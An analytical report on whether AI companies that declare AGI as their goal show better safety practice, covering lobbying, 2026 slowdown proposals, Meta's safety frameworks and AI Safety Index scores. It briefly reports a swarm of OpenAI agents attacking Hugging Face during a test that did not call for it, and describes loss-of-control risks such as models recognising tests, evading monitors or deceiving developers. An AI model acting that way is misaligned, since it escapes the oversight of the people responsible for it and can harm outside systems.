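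A zero stays zero after any adjustment, and the companies with zeros vary enormously in size. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. A month later, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Z.ai can reasonably argue that it has few people to spare, but xAI cannot. Z.ai told the institute that its safety team had at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as preventing jailbreaks.

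### Help for outside researchers

A company can also advance safety research by funding and mentoring outside researchers. Anthropic pays outside researchers to spend four months on safety questions with its staff as mentors. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that UK AISI created. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind distributes $5 million to $15 million a year through a fund. All three companies also supply mentors to MATS, a training program for alignment researchers.

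OpenAI's donation supports UK AISI's projects, which is awkward because UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The money is for independent researchers rather than the testers, but the arrangement still deserves scrutiny.

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer researchers free use of their models, usually worth about $1,000 at most, which large experiments could quickly use up. The institute found no formal mentoring or grant programs at Meta, xAI, Mistral or any of the Chinese companies.

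Mistral and the Chinese companies release their models' weights, which lets anyone examine the models' internal workings. Researchers value this access, which Anthropic and OpenAI give only to a few trusted partners, if at all. DeepSeek also releases snapshots of its models from partway through training, which can help researchers study how a behavior develops.

The count of papers excludes releases of model weights. Companies probably deserve some credit for these releases, since researchers can't do certain kinds of alignment work without weights. But publishing weights also has commercial benefits and lets anyone remove a model's safeguards, so it is weak evidence that a company cares about safety.

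### A split among the declarers

The testing grades of the seven declarers in the Index ranged across almost every level the panel gave. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied with Anthropic for the highest grade, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba tied with Mistral for the lowest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for 68 of the declarers' 81 research publications (84%). A declared AGI goal is therefore a weak predictor of how much a company tests or publishes.

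The comparison with non-declarers is much weaker, because Mistral is the only clear one and Anthropic could go in either group. If Anthropic counts as a declarer, declarers account for all the disclosed tests and counted research, but they also received most of the failing grades. The Index omits Microsoft, Moonshot and four other declarers.

Changes within companies are more revealing. Meta's grade for testing rose between the two editions of the Index, and the company published three pieces of safety research in the first five months of 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. Z.ai had no outside testing done on GLM-5 but delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for outside evaluation. Both companies had declared their goals before these changes and kept them afterward, so something else must explain why they became more careful.

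## Lobbying, calls for a slowdown, and developers that changed their goal

A company gives up relatively little by publishing test results. It can give up far more by supporting a law that would bind it, and it can lose its lead by slowing down. Developers that declare AGI as their goal have fought some safety laws and endorsed others. Several now ask for a slowdown, but most of what they propose depends on their rivals slowing down too.

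For companies that adopted AGI as a goal late, we can also compare commitments before and after the change. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the same three commitments at almost the same times, although only Meta had adopted the goal before the last two.

### Positions on safety laws

Four state bills on frontier AI drew most of the lobbying: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the other three became law. Companies also took positions on federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own AI laws. The Future of Life Institute had recorded these positions by June 2026:

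| Company | AGI as stated goal | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declared | Opposed | No public position | None recorded | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Declared | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Declared | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through affiliated groups | Trade group opposed | Supported |
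| xAI | Declared | Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No public position | No public position |
| Microsoft | Declared | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | Cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Endorsed | Opposed, but prefers federal safety rules to a patchwork of state ones |
| Mistral | Rejected | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

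OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 for similar reasons. OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google said the bill would burden developers and that state oversight could fragment regulation. Meta considered the requirements too broad, especially the pre-release risk assessments. Musk, whose company has the same goal as these three, supported the bill. Anthropic first objected to the bill, then helped shape the final version and concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

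Three of the four declarers with a known position opposed the bill, which fits racing better than caution. But the table includes no American company that clearly lacks the goal, so it can't show whether declarers resist regulation more than other companies do. The trade groups' objections suggest they may not. TechNet, which represents Google among others, opposed SB 53 because it thought the bill too broad and feared that disclosure would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Any technology company could raise those objections, whether or not it aims to build AGI.

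Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach. It would have preferred a federal law but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one.

OpenAI has reversed its position on regulation while keeping AGI as its goal, so the goal can't explain the reversals. In 2023, Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers and require outside audits, while OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2025, he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A year later, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called for a common baseline among the states.

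Mistral, which rejects the idea of AGI, has not been unusually hostile to regulation. In 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the AI Act "far from ideal" but workable, and did not consider it Europe's biggest problem. OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied to limit the act's requirements for general-purpose models. But Mensch was commenting on a law that had already passed and that his company had to obey, so the contrast may be due more to timing and location than to beliefs about AGI.

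### Political money

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future, a much larger fund, is working against many of the same rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz co-founded the group, which has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. It supports a national framework for AI but opposes "burdensome regulation", a term it applies to safety testing before release and liability requirements. By May 2026, it had spent almost $16 million through two subsidiaries. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs, which are independent groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections.

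Leading the Future has raised more than six times what Anthropic gave, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the group has several backers and Anthropic's figure is one company's donation. Brockman's role in the group doesn't make its positions OpenAI's, and the two differ at least in emphasis, since OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Still, OpenAI declares AGI as its goal and its president helped create a campaign against required safety tests, while Anthropic, which avoids the term, donated to the other side.

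### The slowdown proposals of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that they first required several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

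That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. By September he had concluded that the companies themselves had to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

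He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such cooperation.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

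*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favorably to the call, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis also backed it. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes the warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

Two weeks later, the White House produced a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting, and reports that officials were considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,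 sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nvidia does not name AGI as its goal, so companies with and without that goal have again joined the same pledge.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

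But he still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. With the second reason, he treats AI development as a race, in the same essay where he argues for slowing down.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits in November and suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on superintelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human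 control if it far exceeded human understanding.

A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. The leaders of both companies want limits, but Amodei's speed limit would instead restrict how soon a company can use a new model to build the next one.

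### What companies will do alone

Anthropic has kept the one promise in Amodei's September plan that did not depend on anyone else. In October it agreed to outside assessment by METR, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators. Their deep access makes this commitment more informative than most.

Anthropic's other voluntary steps are smaller than those it wants the law to require. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is 16% to 23% as long as the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

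Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. How much the delay hurt the company is harder to judge. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously see the delay as a serious loss, although share prices move for many reasons.

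OpenAI's strongest statement does not depend on what its rivals do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system gave up human control, so the promise would be difficult for outsiders to enforce. The limits that might provide a test of this require agreement with other companies.

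The calls may be sincere even though they depend on others. If Gan's model of the race is right about how little a company gains by slowing down alone, a company that fears AGI would do roughly what Anthropic is doing, taking small steps alone and asking everyone to take larger ones. But a company that only wanted to look responsible could make the same requests, since it would have to slow down only if its rivals and several governments agreed.

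Lobbying can help distinguish the two, because a company that wants common rules should support them when legislators propose them. Anthropic endorsed two of the state bills and paid for a campaign in favor of regulation. OpenAI's position is less consistent. Brockman signed a call for proof of safeguards before each new step, but he co-founded a group that opposes mandatory safety testing before release. He may have changed his mind since the group started, or he may object to particular tests or to state laws rather than to testing itself.

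### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to serve the industry it governs. In September, he had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

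People outside the White House share the suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Mensch has long said that large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals such as Mistral. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He concludes that the industry should not set the pace.

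Amodei's timing does invite this criticism. He argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but it also means that Anthropic, which saw little point in slowing down while it was catching up, came to see a strong case for it once it was ahead.

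Altman and Musk welcomed the idea of a slowdown, which is evidence against the simple charge that it would mainly protect Anthropic's lead, since rivals should then have resisted it. They might still have self-interested reasons, because a trailing company gains if the leader slows down, and all of them might gain from rules that newcomers find expensive. Companies may also want clear federal rules, even if they don't fear AGI, because the alternative can be improvised government action. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a newly released model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the same month, AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

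Most of the leaders who called for limits run companies that declare AGI as their goal. This gives some support to the idea that the goal encourages caution, but only companies at the frontier have much to slow down, and none of the leading ones clearly lacks the goal. Meta has the goal and the resources, but neither VandeHei and Allen nor AIAIAI.FYI names it among the companies asking for limits.

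### Z.ai and the superintelligence statement

In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This goes further than anything Altman or Amodei has proposed.

Zhang's company says its mission is to obtain AGI. That mission is compatible with opposing superintelligence, because someone can want AI that matches people but not AI that far exceeds them. The two positions would be harder to reconcile in practice if AGI quickly helped to build superintelligence, and Liang of DeepSeek and Amodei both think AI might do that.

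Zhang's signature committed Z.ai to very little, because the statement is not binding and no government has adopted the ban it calls for. Eight months later, Z.ai still had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The institute's reviewers criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving existential safety to the government, which they called "complete passivity". The signature is good evidence that a Chinese executive pursuing AGI takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but it shows little about how carefully his company builds its models.

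### Meta before and after

In January 2024, Zuckerberg committed Meta to building general intelligence. In the summer of 2025, he replaced this goal with "personal superintelligence". One of Meta's two safety frameworks came before that change and the other came after it.

In February 2025, Meta presented its first framework as a way to carry out the Seoul commitments (Meta, 2025). According to CDO Magazine's *Meta Unveils AI Framework, Sets Boundaries on Release of High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), Zuckerberg had "long championed" making AGI openly available, so a policy that described models too dangerous to release was a notable limit on his plans. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first framework in April 2026 and opens with the company's vision of superintelligence for everyone.

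| | First framework, February 2025 | Second framework, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| What makes a model "critical" | It would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | The same, or continued development alone could substantially contribute to such a scenario |
| Response to a critical model | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
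| Response to a "high" risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | Heightened access controls |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

Several of these changes make the framework stricter. The first version counted a model as critical only if it "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so a model that greatly helped attackers might escape the label if they could have succeeded without it. The second version adds a lower threshold for risks that arise while Meta is developing a model. The cyberattack scenario is also easier to meet, because it used to involve breaking into a company with the best available protection and now requires only security typical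 of the target.

The new section on loss of control focuses on two failures. Meta could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, perhaps because AI speeds up research until new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or because a model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. Meta could also lose the ability to monitor a model in use if the model disabled or learned to evade its monitors. The section therefore covers automated AI research, which METR had not found in Meta's earlier framework.

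Meta also promises to report evidence that its training methods have made a model's reasoning harder to read, assess the risks of using models internally, and publish a description of how each frontier model should behave. It also says it will run a preliminary assessment before trying a substantially more capable model on a small share of users.

Meta's promise to stop development has become weaker, though less than the new labels suggest. Under the first framework, discovering a critical model would have been enough to make Meta pause development. Staff would then have tried to reduce the risk and checked whether anything else would prevent a catastrophe. If nothing would, Meta could not have resumed development until they found adequate safeguards.

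The second framework instead lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase its table of thresholds does not define. Under the stricter accompanying text, Meta will continue work on a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower. Meta would therefore still have to pause work on a model it couldn't make safe, but it no longer says plainly that it will stop, and it judges for itself whether the safeguards are good enough. The Future of Life Institute counts this among the industry's weakened pledges to pause.

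Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announces the new framework, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That description is fair for the risks the framework covers and its reporting, but the announcement omits that the framework no longer includes "Stop development".

### Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba

The other companies that changed their goal, or came close, have simpler records:

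| Company | Goal | Main commitments before | Main commitments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AGI, January 2024; superintelligence, summer 2025 | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024; frameworks, February 2025 and April 2026; White House accord, September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence, November 2025 | White House, July 2023; Seoul, May 2024; framework, February 2025 | None of the same kind, though its leaders joined the 2026 calls for limits |
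| Alibaba | AGI, February 2025; superintelligence, September 2025 | AIIA, December 2024 | No published framework by June 2026 |
| Amazon | AGI group since 2023, but never the company's stated goal | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024; framework, February 2025 |

Microsoft made all its main commitments before it declared the goal, so the goal can't have caused them. Alibaba signed the Chinese pledge two months before its chief executive named AGI as the company's main aim, and declaring the goal did not lead it to publish a framework. Alibaba did help draft China's binding standard for labeling AI-generated content, which concerns deception and misinformation, not catastrophic risks.

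Of the three developers here that declared AGI as their goal, only Meta made most of its main commitments afterwards. Government requests and the deadline set in Seoul explain that timing much better than the goal does. Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House and Seoul commitments when Meta did, and all three published their first frameworks in the same month. By then Meta had declared AGI as its goal, but Microsoft had not, and Amazon had used the term only in a team's name. Meta's timing therefore doesn't show that pursuing AGI made it more careful.

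Meta's second framework has no such close comparison, and several other things changed along with the goal. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's AI work in 2025, had warned before joining that superintelligence could help rogue actors make biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist and one of the industry's best-known skeptics of existential risk, left that November. The Future of Life Institute dates the company's greater emphasis on catastrophic risks to this change of leadership. Zuckerberg may have hired Wang because of the new goal, which would mean the goal had an indirect effect, but a different hire could have pursued superintelligence with less interest in its dangers.

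The law was also changing. California's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026, three months before Meta published its new version, and European deadlines were approaching. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks as these deadlines neared, though they had not recently changed their goals. Meta's model had also become more capable, so the company had more to test for.

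Competition for staff may have contributed. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He has an interest in believing this, but if he is right, safety practices would spread among companies that compete for the same researchers, whatever goals they declare. Weaker commitments could spread the same way. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do in February 2026, and Meta dropped the words "Stop development" two months later.

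## Overall safety grades, and whether country, law or fear of AI explains them better

Meta's second framework followed a new goal, but also new leaders, new laws and a more capable model, any of which might explain it. Comparing companies raises the same problem, because those that declare AGI as their goal differ from the rest in many other ways. The AI Safety Index is the best evidence for telling these explanations apart, since it combines many kinds of safety practice into one score per company.

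In the Index, developers that declare AGI as their goal score higher or lower than the others depending on which group Anthropic is placed in. A company's country predicts its score better than whether it declares this goal. The strongest predictor is whether its chief executive signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But the three companies whose chief executives signed it are also the three leading developers, so we can't tell from the scores whether fear of AI matters more than closeness to the frontier.

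### How the Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of the Index in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mainly from what the companies had published. They also sent each one a survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers.

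Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades. They judged each company against fixed standards, not against its rivals, and chose their own weights for the indicators. Not every expert graded every area. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. Because every area counts equally, the four indicators for existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten for information sharing.

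The institute chose companies partly by their rank in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because the company was still investing in research aimed at superintelligence.

| Company | AGI as stated goal | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
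|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambiguous | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Declared | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Declared | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Declared | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Declared | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Declared | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Declared | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Declared | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Rejected | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

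The July 2026 edition is still the latest. On December 2, 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed no newer one.

The top three companies have kept the same order in all three editions, but scores lower down vary a lot. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek 0.37 in July 2025, then 1.02, then 0.47, all within a year, though the company's goal stayed the same. A gap of half a point near the bottom of the table therefore means little.

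The scores don't closely track the strength of companies' promises either. In February 2026, between the last two editions, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but its overall score fell by only 0.01. The Future of Life Institute's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December to a B- in July. The experts may have thought that the risk reports and outside reviews added in the new policy made up for the lost pledge.

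### The averages by goal, country and fear

The table compares average scores from July 2026. The last column shows how often randomly reassigning the same scores among the companies would produce a gap at least as large as the actual one, in either direction.

| First group | Second group | Averages | Chance of a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven declarers and Anthropic | Mistral | 1.39 and 0.33 | 33% |
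| Seven declarers | Mistral and Anthropic | 1.21 and 1.50 | 72% |
| Seven declarers | Mistral (Anthropic left out) | 1.21 and 0.33 | 38% |
| Five US-owned companies | Three Chinese companies | 1.78 and 0.74 | 9% |
| Three whose chief executives signed the extinction-risk statement | The other six | 2.32 and 0.75 | 1% |

If Anthropic counts as a declarer, the declarers' average is about four times Mistral's. But Mistral is then the only company in the other group, so its last place is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. If Anthropic is moved to Mistral's group, that group has the higher average, but its 1.50 is the mean of the highest and lowest scores and isn't representative of either company.

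The American lead over China is larger, but it comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average just under 1.0, not far above the Chinese average of 0.74.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also the three companies whose chief executives signed the statement. They score far above Meta and xAI, so signing predicts higher scores even among American companies. Among companies with the same signing status, declaring AGI as a goal has no consistent relationship with scores. Anthropic, the only one of the three signers' companies that hasn't declared that goal, scored about half a point above the average of the other two. Mistral, the only one of the remaining six that hasn't declared it, scored about half a point below the average of the other five.

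### The 2023 statement on extinction

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on May 30, 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 initial signatories included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Yann LeCun, then Meta's research chief, did not sign, according to IT Brew (2023).

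The leaders signed about 18 months before the first edition of the Index, so they weren't signing to improve their grades. A bigger concern is that companies can earn credit on the Index for talking about extreme risk. One indicator covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders discuss catastrophic harm, and signed statements count as evidence. The graders also include David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated this statement, and Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who signed it.

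If we recalculate the averages from the published letter grades, the signers' companies lead by 1.68 points across all six areas. This differs from the 1.56 in the official scores because the letters are rounded. The lead is 1.63 without information sharing, the area that contains the indicator, and 1.74 if existential safety is left out too. Direct credit for talking about extinction therefore doesn't explain the lead. Recalculating can't rule out, however, that the experts were more generous in other areas to companies whose leaders share the experts' fears.

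### When leaders' warnings don't match their companies

Signing is a narrow measure of fear, and the result weakens with a broader measure. Musk is not on the institute's list of xAI signatories, though two of his co-founders are. But he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and put the chance of it going bad at 10–20% in 2024. In 2026 he told the jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". xAI scored 0.65, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

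Adding xAI to the companies whose leaders fear AI lowers their average grade from 2.32 to 1.90, compared with 0.77 for the remaining five. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Z.ai's chief executive signed the 2025 statement against building superintelligence, so his company arguably belongs in the group too. Including it changes the averages to 1.70 and 0.75, a gap that chance would produce 10% of the time.

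It also matters which leader fears AI. Hassabis has argued that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The reviewers criticized Google for being largely uncooperative on policy despite Hassabis' warnings. If Pichai's views determine how Google acts on policy, Hassabis' signature is a poor guide to that part of its record.

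Altman's warnings have softened. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but by 2025 he expected living through the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI's score still rose from 2.10 to 2.28 between July 2025 and July 2026. The institute noticed that Anthropic's warnings became sharper as its commitments weakened. It reports that Amodei puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. He published his most serious public warning in January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

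Companies' behavior therefore doesn't reliably change when their leaders' statements do. Leaders' fears may still have shaped the companies early on, through the people they hired and the rules they wrote, and those effects may last after the leaders' tone changes.

### Two pairs of companies

Comparing companies from the same country holds the law and political pressure roughly constant. Anthropic and xAI are both American, both train models near the frontier, and both have leaders who publicly warn of disaster from AI, yet Anthropic's overall safety score was four times xAI's. Of the two, only xAI openly declares AGI as its goal, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that declaring it leads to better safety practice.

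The largest difference is in governance, where Anthropic received a B and xAI an F. Anthropic has published a policy protecting employees who report that it is breaking its own safety framework, and in February 2026 it added more ways to report this. The reviewers found that xAI had not settled who makes decisions under its framework. They also cited reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale, which contributed to xAI's F for current harms. Despite Musk's warnings, xAI doesn't seem to have given anyone the job and the authority to act on them.

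Z.ai and DeepSeek are a closer match because both are Chinese, declare AGI as their goal, and release their models' weights. Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. Z.ai's chief executive and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risk, while DeepSeek's founder rarely mentions danger. The difference in scores is what we would expect if fear made companies more careful.

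But the gap was only 0.10 in December 2025, and about half of today's gap comes from the "current harms" area, which relies heavily on models' scores in standard safety tests. The rest comes from safety frameworks, where the reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a dedicated team, and from information sharing. Endorsing the superintelligence statement is one of the information-sharing indicators, so Z.ai benefits directly from its chief executive's signature.

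### Chinese rules

Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises than American ones, partly because the government tells them much of what to do. National laws and regulations require them to register algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of their training data. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service, remove it from app stores or take away its license.

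Local laws in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai mostly promote the AI industry, and a company that ignores them mainly risks losing subsidies or access to computing power. National technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to decide whether a company has met its legal duties, so they are close to compulsory. DeepSeek helped draft one on generative AI security that doesn't mention frontier risks.

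No binding national rule explains the overall grades either. But Chinese law concentrates on harms that are already happening, such as illegal content, and this fits the pattern of grades across areas. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C- for current harms, their best grade in any area and well above Meta's D- and xAI's F. All three Chinese companies received an F for existential safety, which the law doesn't cover.

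The law can't explain why the Chinese companies differ from each other, since all three are under the same national rules. But DeepSeek may face an additional restriction, as the institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. A grade that depends on public statements will underrate a company that can't freely make them. Such a restriction would be a reasonable excuse for Liang's silence about catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for not publishing safety tests, because DeepSeek regularly publishes detailed technical papers about its models.

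### American and European laws

Safety frameworks, once voluntary, are becoming a legal requirement in the United States and Europe. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 introduce similar requirements in 2027, and the Illinois law adds independent audits. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to write one. Whether these rules apply to a developer depends mainly on the computing power used to train its models and, in the American states, on its revenue, regardless of its stated goal.

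The laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. California and New York cover four kinds:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

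California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, followed by updates every four weeks until the company has resolved it.

Law could explain part of the gap between American and Chinese companies, because American developers now have to publish documents that the Index rewards. It doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which are both subject to California's law. Mistral's score is even harder to explain by law, because the company must comply with Europe's AI Act and still received the lowest score of all.

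These laws were new when the institute gathered its evidence, and companies may not have adapted to them yet. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although SB 53 already obliged it to report some. Future grades may reflect the law more than these do.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. If a company first commissions an outside audit under these rules, the audit will be weak evidence of the company's own priorities, as a new safety framework already is.

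### Closeness to the frontier, money and open weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the highest scores, the most capable public models and the chief executives who signed the extinction-risk statement. Their more capable models alone could explain their higher scores, since such models give a company more to test for.

The Index can also make companies behind the frontier look worse than they are. It applies the same standards to everyone, so a company receives an F for publishing no tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, even if the model is too weak to do so. Mistral could reasonably argue that it needs fewer precautions than OpenAI. So could DeepSeek and Z.ai, though their argument becomes less convincing as their models improve.

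Still, a capable model doesn't guarantee good safety practice. The institute counts xAI among the frontier companies, yet xAI's score almost halved between December 2025 and July 2026. The order of events at Anthropic also suggests that fear of AI explains safety practice better than a leading position does. Its founders wrote about catastrophic risk and held back the first version of Claude while OpenAI was ahead of them, so their caution didn't come from leading the field. But this is only one company, and the other two signers' companies were already leaders in 2023.

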